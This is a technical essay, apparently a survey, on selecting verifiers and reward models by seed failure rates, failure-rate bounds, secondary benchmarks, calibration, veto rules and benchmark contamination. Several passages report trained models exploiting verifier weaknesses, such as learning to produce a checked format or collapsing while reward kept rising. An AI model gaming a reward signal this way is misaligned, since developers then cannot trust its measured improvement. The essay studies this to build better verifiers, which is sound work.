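The experiment used tiny models on an artificial task, and nobody has repeated it with verifiers. Still, a developer worried about new source families might learn more from trying a second base model than from a sixth fine-tuning seed.

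Sharing a base doesn't remove all variation either. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models shared one language model but had separate final layers. The variance of their rewards for the same response averaged more than 4. Some of this variance may be harmless, because reward models trained on pairs of responses can differ by a constant in all their scores for a prompt and still rank the responses the same way.

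### Fifty-nine runs each of 36 recipes

Choi and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on failed runs of verifiers. They fine-tuned nine language models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to Qwen3-14B, to decide whether an answer to a question was hallucinated. Combining each model with four training set sizes gave 36 recipes, and they ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. The seed also determined which examples a run drew from a larger pool, so some of the variation between runs comes from differences in their training data.

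They scored every run on the same 500 examples by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hallucinated answers and the accuracy on sound ones. A verifier that gives every answer the same verdict scores 0.5. The performance bar was 0.70, and they set the maximum failure rate at 10%.

One recipe trained RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples. Its mean score was 0.884, well above the bar, but 12 of its 59 runs fell below the bar. Most runs scored about 0.97 and several of the failed ones were close to chance, so almost no run scored near the mean. Another recipe had a similar mean of 0.90 and no failures in 59 runs.

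Choi and colleagues then compared six approval rules that a developer might use to decide, from common summaries, which recipes were safe to run again. For the last column of the table, they split each recipe's runs at random 1,000 times, each time applying each rule to 29 runs and counting failures among the other 30.

| Approve the recipe if | Approved from 5 runs | Approved from 59 runs | Of these, recipes with over 10% failures | Approvals followed by over 10% failures in other runs |
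|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.0% |
| Median is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.3% |
| Lower end of a bootstrap interval for the mean is at least 0.70 | 25 | 27 | 15 | 45.7% |
| Mean minus two standard deviations is at least 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4.3% |
| No more than 10% of runs failed | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Upper limit on the failure rate is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

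The rule based on the mean approved 27 recipes, and 15 of them failed in more than one run in ten. A bootstrap interval, which estimates the uncertainty of the mean by resampling the runs, didn't help, because the mean can be estimated precisely even when some runs fail. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody designed these rules to control a failure rate. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that readers treat a good mean as a sign that a recipe is safe to rerun.

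Subtracting two standard deviations worked well with 29 or more runs. With five runs it approved more recipes than with 59, although a cautious rule should approve fewer when it has fewer runs to go on. If none of the five runs happens to collapse, the measured standard deviation is small and the recipe looks safe.

Judging recipes by the upper limit on their failure rate led to the fewest mistakes, but three recipes missed approval despite failing in only 3 to 5 of their 59 runs. A recipe needs at least 22 runs to be approved under this rule.

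Failure rates depend on the training settings. Choi and colleagues trained without a warmup, an initial gradual increase in the learning rate that earlier research recommends for stable fine-tuning. Many published recipes also omit it. In a separate comparison with Mistral-7B, a second recipe with longer training, a lower learning rate, larger adapters and a different prompt cut the share of failed runs from 21% to 2%. A developer who sees failures can therefore often fix the recipe instead of discarding it.

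Wrong labels may also make a recipe more likely to collapse. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of LLaMA-2 used training data with 40% of the labels flipped. One run showed no drop in performance, one dropped 11% and one collapsed. Few verifiers are trained on labels that bad, but labels based only on final answers do contain errors.

### The same procedure on new data

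Models that trained without failed runs on one dataset did not reliably do so on another. Choi and colleagues retrained four of the models to detect hallucinations in dialogue and in summaries, with the settings they had used for 500 question-answering examples. The table gives the number of failed runs, with the median score in brackets.

| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
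| BERT-base | 0 of 59 (0.97) | 20 of 29 (0.68) | 5 of 29 (0.80) |
| BERT-large | 11 of 59 (0.95) | 28 of 29 (0.63) | 15 of 29 (0.66) |
| RoBERTa-base | 46 of 59 (0.58) | 21 of 29 (0.54) | 28 of 29 (0.50) |
| RoBERTa-large | 13 of 59 (0.97) | 28 of 29 (0.50) | 26 of 29 (0.50) |

All eight new recipes failed in at least 17% of their runs, but not all in the same way. BERT-base on dialogue had a median of 0.68, so a typical run learned the task fairly well and just missed the bar, while RoBERTa-large fell to chance. The new runs were also shorter, with 75 training steps instead of 120, which may have contributed to the failures. A developer who moves a recipe to new data should count failures again and look at the scores to see whether the bar is too high for the recipe or the training is unstable.

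### What each criterion estimates

The **mean** estimates the expected score of the next run. It suits someone who will retrain many times and for whom each lost point matters about the same. Its standard error is the seed spread divided by the square root of the number of runs, so small differences take many runs to detect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose spread was 4.4 points, calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect a 6.3-point difference reliably, and about 40 for a 3.2-point difference. In *CRAX* (2026), which trains agents by reinforcement learning, the 95% margin of error on the mean score was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

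A large lead from a single pair of runs can disappear on repetition. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, trained a language model to repair plans, using either example plans that a checking program had accepted or plans that the model itself had picked. With one seed, training on the accepted plans led to 102 correct plans out of 160, against 69 for the self-picked plans. Over eight new seeds, the accepted plans were clearly better twice, clearly worse once, and not clearly different the other five times. But training on the accepted plans improved the model with every one of eight seeds, from 1 correct plan in 80 to between 45 and 70. Salas counted seeds, not plans, as the independent observations in both tests, because 160 plans from one run don't show how another run would do.

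*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found a similar problem in sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features. Of 34 quality measures, nine ranked the same variant first under all three training seeds, and another nine ranked a different variant first with each seed.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects to comparing methods by varying only the seed, because the runs cover a small and unrepresentative part of what each method can do. The objection applies to general claims, such as a claim that one kind of training data beats another, since each kind might need its own learning rate. It matters less for choosing which of several fully specified recipes to run again.

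The **median** estimates the score of a typical run. A failed run hardly changes it, so it describes the successful runs well but gives little sign that any failed.

The **worst seed** estimates a low point in the distribution of scores across runs, and how low depends on the number of runs. If scores are independent and ties are rare, the next run has a one-in-six chance of scoring below the worst of five and a one-in-eleven chance of scoring below the worst of ten. Later runs can therefore score below the worst seed so far. The worst score tends to fall as the developer adds runs, for the same reason that the highest score in a sweep tends to rise with more candidates.

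The worst of the 59 runs of Choi and colleagues' BERT-base recipe scored 0.798. If a developer had made only five of those runs, chosen at random, the worst would have scored about 0.92 on average. A recipe with ten runs will tend to have a lower worst score than an equally good one with five, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers of runs. If one recipe has more than five, the developer can average the worst score over all possible sets of five instead of discarding the extra runs.

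The **seed spread** estimates how far runs scatter around the mean. It includes item noise, and it doesn't distinguish mild scatter in every run from a rare collapse. It also differs from spread across domains, which Zaveri's rule penalised. With five runs, the estimate is very imprecise. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true spread is 0.60 to 2.87 times the measured spread. A measured spread of 2 points is compatible with a true spread of 1.2 to 5.7 points, so two recipes with measured spreads of 1 and 2 points may have the same true spread.

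**Mean minus two standard deviations** combines two of these estimates. If scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% of runs fall below this value. An unstable recipe's scores aren't normally distributed, but five runs are often too few to show that.

| Runs | Expected worst seed, in standard deviations below the mean | Interval for the true spread, as a multiple of the measured one | Chance of seeing no failure if 20% of runs fail |
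|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.52 to 6.29 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 11% |
| 22 | 1.91 | 0.77 to 1.43 | 0.7% |

The second and third columns assume normally distributed scores, but the last column doesn't. If one run in five fails, a sample of five seeds will contain no failures about a third of the time, and its mean, worst seed and spread will all look good.

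### Putting a limit on the failure rate

If a recipe's failure rate is b and its runs are independent, the chance that N runs all clear the bar is (1 − b)ᴺ. To find an upper limit U after a clean record, set this chance equal to a small error level δ:

(1 − U)ᴺ = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/N)

If none of n independent training runs fails, the upper bound on the recipe's failure rate is U = 1 − δ^(1/n) at confidence 1 − δ. A recipe with a failure rate above U would produce n clean runs with probability less than δ. At 90% confidence (δ = 0.10), the bound is 37% after five clean runs and 10% after 22. At 95% confidence, it is 5% after 59 clean runs.

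When some runs fail, the upper limit is the highest failure rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is at least δ. This is the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For the RoBERTa-large recipe, which failed in 12 of 59 runs, the limit is 28.6% at 90% confidence. For a recipe that failed in 3 of 59 runs (5%), it is 11.0%.

The bound holds for any distribution of scores. It requires independent runs of an unchanged recipe, a threshold fixed in advance and a count of every run, including discarded ones. Even with a good recipe, the bound is often too high to justify approval. A recipe that fails 5% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting an upper limit below 10% from 59 runs, and a 32% chance from 22.

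An ordinary sweep with five runs per recipe can't establish a low failure rate. One failure in five runs is compatible with any rate from 2% to 58%, with 90% confidence at each end. A developer who needs a low upper limit on the failure rate should first choose a recipe and then make a new set of runs. The original five shouldn't count, since the recipe may have been chosen because none of them failed.

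The time needed to repeat training varies widely. Choi and colleagues trained and evaluated 59 BERT-base detectors in about 7 minutes and 59 Qwen3-14B detectors in 2.6 hours, each on 500 examples. For a large verifier trained by reinforcement learning, even five runs may be too many. For language-model pretraining, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests a substitute for seed spread that needs only one run: the variation among that run's last few checkpoints. This variation can indicate how large a difference between recipes must be to be meaningful, but it can't reveal a failure rate, because the checkpoints all share one seed.

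### If only one checkpoint will be used

As with the invented recipe A, a developer who will deploy only one checkpoint can ignore the other seeds if they can test that checkpoint directly on the kind of outputs it will judge and will never retrain it. Failed runs then waste only compute. The RoBERTa-large recipe failed in 12 of 59 runs, so it takes 1.25 runs on average to get a detector that clears the bar.

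If the verifier is retrained, the failure rate matters again. Checking each new version keeps failed ones from being deployed, but a high failure rate means more training runs, more labels and more delay.

The other seeds also matter when the available tests miss a change that the verifier will encounter in use. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models scored nearly the same on familiar data but still preferred different outputs, and Jordan's classifiers varied most on the pictures least like their training data. In these conditions, neither a checkpoint's good score nor the scores of the other seeds show how it will handle the new material.

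The other seeds can still reveal a problem without labels. Suppose two runs give different accept-or-reject verdicts on 10% of the outputs from a new source. Exactly one run is wrong about each of those outputs, so their error rates average at least 5%. If the same two runs differed on only 3% of the selection set, the new source is probably harder for this recipe than the selection set was. Agreement is less informative, because runs from one base model may make the same mistakes.

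### Picking the run to use

Once a developer has chosen a recipe, they still have to choose one of its runs. A simple way is to name a seed before training and use that run regardless of its result, which avoids selection optimism among the runs. But the preset seed is as likely to fail as any other, so with a 20% failure rate, one preset run in five will be unusable.

Taking the median run is safer. With five runs and a 20% failure rate, the median falls below the bar only if at least three runs fail, which happens about 6% of the time. The median run also represents the recipe well, so it suits detailed analysis in a research paper. *LODESTAR* used the median of its three runs for this purpose. But taking the median means passing over higher-scoring runs, some of which may really be better.

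Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, also chose a median run, from ten runs of a classifier that detects metaphors. The scores ranged from 0.706 to 0.734, and they picked seed 42, at 0.716. They then used seed 42 again to train on a reduced dataset, so that any drop wouldn't come from "switching to a less stable random seed". This does little to prevent that, because the same seed produces a different order of examples when the data change. Yang and Park tested whether the initial weights or the data order could be lucky on their own, by combining the initial weights of ten pretraining runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score didn't predict how well its initial weights would do with another data order, or its data order with other weights, so being typical or lucky is a property of the whole run rather than of the seed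 number.

Choosing the run with the highest selection score makes the most use of runs that already exist. If each of five runs has a 20% chance of failing, this rule picks a failed run only when all five fail, which has a probability of 0.03%. Bethard regards it as a safe use of seeds, no different from choosing a learning rate on validation data. The chosen run still needs a final test because selection optimism inflates its score.

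The gain from picking the best run depends on how much of the spread between runs is real. Suppose a developer picks the best of five runs on a set like Jordan's test set, and the scores are roughly normal. For BERT-base, the best run's measured lead over the average would be about 0.9 points, less than 0.1 of it real. For BERT-large, the lead would be about 2.6 points, about 2.2 of it real.

Picking a checkpoint on one distribution and deploying it on another reduces the gain further. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each of their activation probes with 100 seeds. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which makes them closely related to verifiers. Choosing the best seed on validation data instead of the median one lowered the weighted error on differently distributed test data by a mean of 0.008 and a median of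 0.003 across designs. Replacing a plain linear probe with the best design, using the median seed for both, lowered it by 0.039. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the one chosen on validation data.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that whether a seed's good result carries over to another test set can depend on the dataset. The paper measured how often a classifier's label for an image could be proven to stay the same under small changes to the image. The correlation between seeds' results on one test set and their results on another was at least 0.966 for handwritten digits, but as low as 0.311 for pictures of frost on Mars.

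If a developer already has several runs of the chosen recipe, it is usually sensible to pick the best one and test it on fresh data. Even when its lead is mostly luck, its expected quality is no lower than that of a preset seed, as long as the selection set resembles the outputs the verifier will judge. A preset seed makes more sense when there is no spare data for a final test, or when the budget allows only one run. A developer who can run several verifiers at once may not have to pick one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining the scores of five reward models worked better than using one, especially when the five had different pretraining seeds, though it didn't correct mistakes that all five shared.

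## Secondary benchmarks and tests of the intended use

Repeating a recipe shows how much its score depends on the seed, but it can't reveal anything the main test misses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can still rank outputs differently. A secondary benchmark is a different test that can be used to reject a candidate or break a tie. Most of the evidence about such tests comes from verifiers themselves, and it supports adding tests that resemble the intended use rather than more general tests of accuracy.

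### What a second benchmark can catch

A verifier may have learned the format of the main test. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, checked for this on JudgeBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The 154 questions in its knowledge section end by asking for the answer letter five times in a row, as in "KKKKK". The repetition has no bearing on which answer is right, so Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters and rescored five reward models from one developer, Skywork. Four of them lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points, or seven to nine questions each. The fifth, which had the highest original score, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, or 21 questions, and dropped behind one of the others that it had led by 5.8 points. The larger drop suggests overfitting to the format, but 154 questions are too few to prove it.

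A model's average score can also rise while it gets worse at one skill. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains. On most prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones. They also trained 120 reward models. With one base model, training on a Skywork dataset instead of a Tulu dataset raised the best average score from 63.5 to 66.7. But the factuality score fell from 74.3% to 62.9%, far more than chance would explain on 475 prompts. A developer who wanted a hallucination detector should have preferred the model with the lower average. Training on both datasets gave an average of 68.2 and a factuality score of 73.3%.

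The third problem, a good score that doesn't carry over to the intended use, is harder to detect.

### RewardBench 2 and two uses of a reward model

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection. One language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven evaluations, covering maths, code, factual knowledge and instruction following, and each reward model picked one. A reward model's average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average accuracy of its picks.

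They then used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning, always starting from the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the trained model, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| As above, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
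| Different lineage or different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at best-of-16 selection. But reinforcement learning with it raised the language model's score only to 54.5, hardly better than with no training. The reward model was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the language model was a Tulu model.

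Whether the benchmark appears to predict the result of reinforcement learning depends on which reward models are compared. Across all 17 in the paper, the correlation between benchmark scores and results after training is 0.72. Without the three that were deliberately made bad, it is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore rule out a very poor reward model, but it was misleading among the plausible ones. The 14 plausible models spanned 19 points on the benchmark, but the results of training with them spanned only 1.2 points. Even that small range may be noise, because each result comes from the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings.

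Another accuracy benchmark would not have helped. Across the 17 models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with four other sets of scores. The three Llama-based reward models also had the top three scores on the original RewardBench, so a developer who checked it would have become more confident in the wrong choice.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan to do reinforcement learning to reuse the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than its checkpoint. Developers would keep the training data and settings but start from a model of the same lineage as the policy they will train. The result is a new recipe that needs its own runs and tests. For best-of-N selection, Malik and colleagues consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to choosing a finished checkpoint.

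Even a correlation of 0.87 across a wide range of models isn't enough to choose between models with similar scores. Among the nine reward models in the first group, the one with the highest benchmark score came fourth in best-of-16 selection. Other benchmarks predict less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models adapt to individual users, reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. Both were higher than the correlations for the two older benchmarks it was compared with.

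### Equal rankings, different training results

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning also require different properties of a verifier's scores. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers that read a coding agent's whole attempt to fix a software issue and output the probability that the fix works. Using two early versions, A and B, to pick one attempt out of 32 raised the share of solved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 points, respectively. When they served as the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

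A and B differed on two other measures. A had a higher AUROC (0.764, compared with 0.669 for B) and a lower expected calibration error (0.077, compared with 0.210). To compute this error, one groups outputs by score, takes the gap between each group's average score and the share of its outputs that are correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the group's size. If 60% of the outputs that score about 0.9 are correct, the gap for that group is about 0.3.

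Best-of-N selection uses only the highest-scoring attempt, so with 32 attempts, a verifier can misorder the other 31 without changing the result. In reinforcement learning, every attempt earns a reward, so a verifier that scores some failed attempts high and some working ones low repeatedly pushes the agent in the wrong direction.

The case for calibration is less clear. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for other attempts at the same task, so adding 0.1 to every score changes nothing. Calibration errors do harm when they differ between attempts, or when the developer adds the score to another reward, as Shum and colleagues did in their final system. B was worse than A on both measures, so we can't tell from the comparison which weakness caused the collapse. Two verifiers are also a small sample, although a later comparison gave a similar result.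 An agent trained with a poorly calibrated verifier solved 15.0% of the tasks in Terminal Bench, against 31.3% for an agent trained with the final verifier alone.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with two models that write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two responses. RRM-32B, a trained reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a general model, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. When each supplied the rewards for training a smaller model, that model improved steadily with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. *R-Align* proposes that RRM-32B was more often right for bad reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro judged the reasoning unsound in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, against 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B may also have had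 an advantage because the model being trained, Qwen3-8B, belongs to the same family.

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, including the one that collapsed. A trial reinforcement learning run is therefore a useful secondary test only if the developer scores the trained model with something other than the verifier that rewarded it.

### Errors with unequal costs

A test of the intended use should also count false acceptances and false rejections separately. The olympiad system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* searches until its verifiers accept a proof. Rejecting a correct proof only delays the search, because the proof stays in the pool and can still be revised or submitted at the end. But if the verifiers accept a wrong proof, the search for that problem ends and no later stage writes new proofs.

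The system's developers tested three checkpoints as verifiers on 300 proofs. Each checkpoint judged every proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight judgments gave full marks. The published rates imply that 123 of the proofs were correct and 177 wrong, which gives the accuracies in the last column.

| Verifier | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
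| General checkpoint | 31.6% | 22.8% | 72% |
| Checkpoint from reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 64.2% | 66% |
| Checkpoint from fine-tuning | 4.5% | 69.1% | 69% |
| The last two together, all 16 judgments | 1.1% | 81.3% | 66% |
| The last two together, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 66% |

Choosing by accuracy would have selected the general checkpoint, which accepted 56 wrong proofs. The developers instead used the other two checkpoints and required all 16 judgments to agree. This accepted only two wrong proofs but rejected 72 more correct ones. On this set, their choice is better if a false acceptance is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false rejection (72/54).

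The true false-acceptance rate may be higher than 1.1%, because the labels came from a jury of three other language models, which may make the same mistakes as the verifiers. At the 2026 olympiad, the system's verifiers and the jury each gave its proofs about 32 points in total. The official score was 30, and both overestimates came entirely from the same two problems.

In best-of-N selection, by contrast, a few false acceptances can lead to a wrong choice even when the verifier is usually right. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* randomly reversed verdicts from a perfect checker of school-maths answers. The table shows how often the answer chosen from 32 candidates was correct.

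| Verifier | Best-of-32 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.772 |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 |
| 30% reversed | 0.287 |
| 50% reversed | 0.211 |
| Checks only the answer's format | 0.213 |
| No verifier, most common answer | 0.455 |

A verifier that is right 90% of the time loses so much because wrong answers usually outnumber right ones. Suppose three of 32 answers to a hard question are correct. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the verifier accepts on average 2.7 correct answers and 2.9 wrong ones, so a random pick from these is right about half the time. With 30% reversed, using the verifier was worse than ignoring it and taking the most common answer.

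The same random errors did little harm in reinforcement learning. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from a perfect reward. A correct answer then receives 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favors correct answers. The format check, whose errors are systematic, achieved only 30% and 16%, because the model learned to produce the format. The experiment used one small model and two seeds, but it helps to explain verifier B. Accuracy doesn't distinguish random errors, which can average out over many answers, from systematic ones, which the model learns to exploit.

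### Veto, tie-breaker or weighted average

A developer can combine a main score and a secondary score in three ways. With a veto, the developer rejects any candidate whose secondary score is more than a stated margin below that of a reference, such as the verifier now in use, and then picks the candidate with the highest main score among the rest. With a tie-breaker, the developer uses the secondary score only when the main scores are too close to separate. A weighted average merges the two scores into one.

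Suppose the reference scores 79 on the secondary benchmark, the veto margin is 5 points, and main scores within 1 point count as tied.

| Checkpoint | Main score | Secondary score | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0 | 76 | Veto |
| B | 85.5 | 78 | Tie-breaker |
| C | 83.0 | 84 | Average with equal weights |

All three rules are reasonable, and each selects a different checkpoint. The average is also easy to manipulate, because A wins if the secondary score has a weight of 10%, B wins at 25% and C wins at 50%. An average makes sense when the weights have a meaning outside the selection, such as the expected share of each kind of output in use, but it still lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another.

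There is some evidence against that kind of compensation. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of one language model and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a language model in training learns to exploit any weakness in the reward model. Nine reward models is a small sample, but the result supports a veto on each important category when the verifier will be used for training.

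Other evidence favours combining scores. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models and tested which published facts about a language model predicted its reward model's quality. Several single benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or higher with that quality but identified the top few models poorly. A weighted combination of four benchmarks and the model's size identified 18% more of the top five to ten on average than the best single benchmark. They fitted the final weights on the same 40 models, so part of this gain may be selection optimism. A developer with three recipes also has far fewer results from which to learn the weights.

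A secondary measure used only as a tie-breaker changes the selection least, because it can't overrule a clear lead on the main score. Shum and colleagues made this kind of choice when deciding the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data. For one of two coding agents, a ratio of one to four gave the highest best-of-32 result, 71.8% against 71.0% for two to one, a difference of four issues out of 500. They chose the two-to-one verifier, which had a lower calibration error (0.121 against 0.299) and a slightly higher AUROC.

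### Every extra benchmark adds chances of error

If each veto has a 5% chance of rejecting a candidate that is truly as good as the reference, at least one of five independent vetoes will reject it with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. This figure is realistic even when the benchmarks test similar skills, because benchmarks with separate examples have largely independent measurement noise.

Wider margins reduce these false alarms. Suppose each benchmark has 1,000 examples, and on 10% of them either the candidate or the reference is right, but not both. The standard error of the difference in their scores is then √(0.1/1,000), or 1 point. Rejecting candidates that score more than 1.64 points below the reference gives the 5% false-alarm rate. A margin of 2.33 points lowers it to 1% per benchmark and about 5% across all five. But if a candidate's true score on one benchmark is 3 points below the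 reference's, the wider margin also lowers the chance of rejecting it on that benchmark from 91% to 75%.

A stricter veto requires showing that the candidate isn't worse than the reference by more than the margin. Companies use such rules, called guardrails, when they test changes to a website or an app. If a sound candidate has an 80% chance of passing each guardrail, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five of a set of independent ones. In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), Schultzberg, who works on Spotify's system for such tests, recommends allowing for this when planning how much data to collect.

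If a good result on any one benchmark is enough to justify choosing a new verifier, each added benchmark raises the risk of choosing one that is no better. If a developer compares two equally good verifiers on five benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of showing a false win for the new one, there is a 23% chance of at least one false win. Schultzberg therefore corrects for the number of measures that can justify a change and leaves out guardrails, because an extra guardrail can only block a change. With two such measures and ten guardrails, each of the two is tested at a significance level of 0.025, rather than the 0.004 that counting all twelve would require. In a sweep, if a guardrail wrongly rejects a checkpoint, the developer moves to the next candidate and loses the difference in quality between the two.

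### Contaminated benchmarks

A public benchmark can leak into the training data of the verifiers it is supposed to test. In 2024 a Skywork reward model ranked first on RewardBench, but *Skywork-Reward* (2024) stated that it was unclear whether high scores there reflected overfitting or better rewards. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, natolambert then compared the prompts in the 2,985-item benchmark with those in Skywork's preference data and found 673 matches, 233 of them in one maths subset. Any shared run of seven words counted as a match, so some matches may be stock phrases.

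Nobody seems to have copied the benchmark deliberately. Part of the training data came from a language model asked to make up prompts, and the overlap probably arose because this model had seen some of the benchmark's prompts in its own training. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the language model trained with Skywork's top-ranked reward model did no better with voters than the original model without that training. They scored 1173 and 1178 respectively on the voting scale, with overlapping intervals.

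Removing exact matches misses reworded questions and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. Good results on several public benchmarks don't rule out contamination, since all of them may have leaked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its models lead on seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, on which one of them later lost 13.6 points. Malik and colleagues drew about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations with real users, which protected the benchmark when it appeared but can't keep it out of later training data. A few hundred labelled outputs from the developer's own application, kept private, make a safer secondary benchmark.

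### When only the batch size changes

Small differences can also come from the scoring software. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who scored one reward model three times on the same data, changing only the batch size (the number of examples processed at once), which should not affect the result. The accuracy was 0.429 with a batch size of 1, 0.476 with 2 and 0.480 with 3.

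Several faults contributed. To process texts of different lengths together, the software pads the short ones and may cut the long ones. In many reward models, the score is computed at a marker at the end of the text, and cutting the text can remove that marker. The user had also set the wrong conversation format, and rounding errors vary with the batch size. This reward model was especially sensitive because its average scores for the better and worse responses in a pair were nearly the same, so tiny changes could reverse their ranking.

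Turning off truncation, padding on the other side and using the right format narrowed the range to 0.452–0.461. But a sound reward model still scored 0.764 with a batch size of 1 and 0.776 with a batch size of 20, and Interconnects describes an error of 1–3% as unavoidable for most results of this kind. A veto with a 2-point margin could therefore reject a checkpoint because of the batch size. Developers should score all candidates with the same software, format and batch size, and score one checkpoint at several batch sizes before setting the margin.

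## Fixing the selection rule before the results are seen

By the end of a sweep, a developer may have a peak score, a mean, a worst-seed score, a spread across seeds and several secondary benchmark scores for each recipe. These measures often favour different candidates, so a developer who chooses the measure after seeing the scores can justify almost any candidate. Writing down the selection rule beforehand prevents this. Nobody seems to have tested whether this leads to better verifiers. The argument for it comes from statistics and from experience with other kinds of model.

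### One set of scores, different winners

In *SIMAUTHOR*, Wang, Piao and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting a language model to write programs that simulate medical signals, such as heart sounds. They scored each program from 0 to 1 on how closely its simulated recordings resemble real ones. Their proposed method, SimAuthor, revises an existing program using a report on how its output differs from real recordings. A second method revises a written strategy and writes a new program from it each time, and a third revises the program using only its score. They ran each method with three seeds on six medical conditions. The table shows two of them.

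| Method | Chronic lung disease | Long-QT syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| SimAuthor | 0.689, 0.672, 0.521 | 0.594, 0.568, 0.541 |
| Strategy rewriting | 0.588, 0.549, 0.529 | 0.582, 0.554, 0.501 |
| Score-only search | 0.577, 0.455, 0.398 | 0.655, 0.532, 0.395 |

For lung disease, SimAuthor has the highest peak, mean and median, but strategy rewriting has a slightly better worst seed and a third of the spread across seeds. For long-QT syndrome, score-only search has both the highest peak and the lowest worst seed. On each of the other four conditions, a single method leads on peak, mean, median and worst seed, so the choice among these summaries often makes no difference, though a different method always has the smallest spread. Wang and colleagues used the median in their main comparison and published every seed's score, so readers can check the results under other summaries.

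### Choosing a rule is also a selection

Suppose five reasonable rules pick five different checkpoints, each of which is right 80% of the time. A developer scores all five on a final test set of 1,000 outputs, then adopts the rule whose checkpoint scored highest. By the same calculation as for the top scorer in a sweep, the reported score is about 1.5 points too high if the errors in the scores are independent, and about 0.7 points too high if they have a correlation of 0.75. The published report may mention only one rule and one checkpoint, so readers can't tell that the developer chose the rule by its test score.

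The final score stays unbiased if the developer picks the rule using only the selection set and then uses the final test set once. The choice can still be a poor one, because people tend to favour a recipe they invented or have already promised to a customer. A claim that one recipe beats another also means little if the developer picked the measure because that recipe wins on it. This can happen even if the developer tries only one rule, as long as different scores would have made a different rule seem natural.

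### The neural-recording checkpoint

*A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* describes a model whose developers faced this problem. It is the example from the first section, where they shipped the lowest-scoring of four checkpoints. The model fills in missing stretches of nerve-cell activity by predicting where activity occurs and which pattern it follows. The last training stage teaches it to work from its own predicted locations instead of the true ones. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if the model always ranked the right pattern first and 0.5 if it always ranked that pattern second.

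They chose the epoch with the best validation score in one run. They also ran the stage with three other seeds to check that its benefit exceeded the variation between seeds.

| Run | Epoch chosen | Validation score | Deployment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 24 | 0.21359 | 0.20351 |
| Seed 101 | 56 | 0.21254 | 0.20581 |
| Seed 202 | 35 | 0.21225 | 0.20447 |
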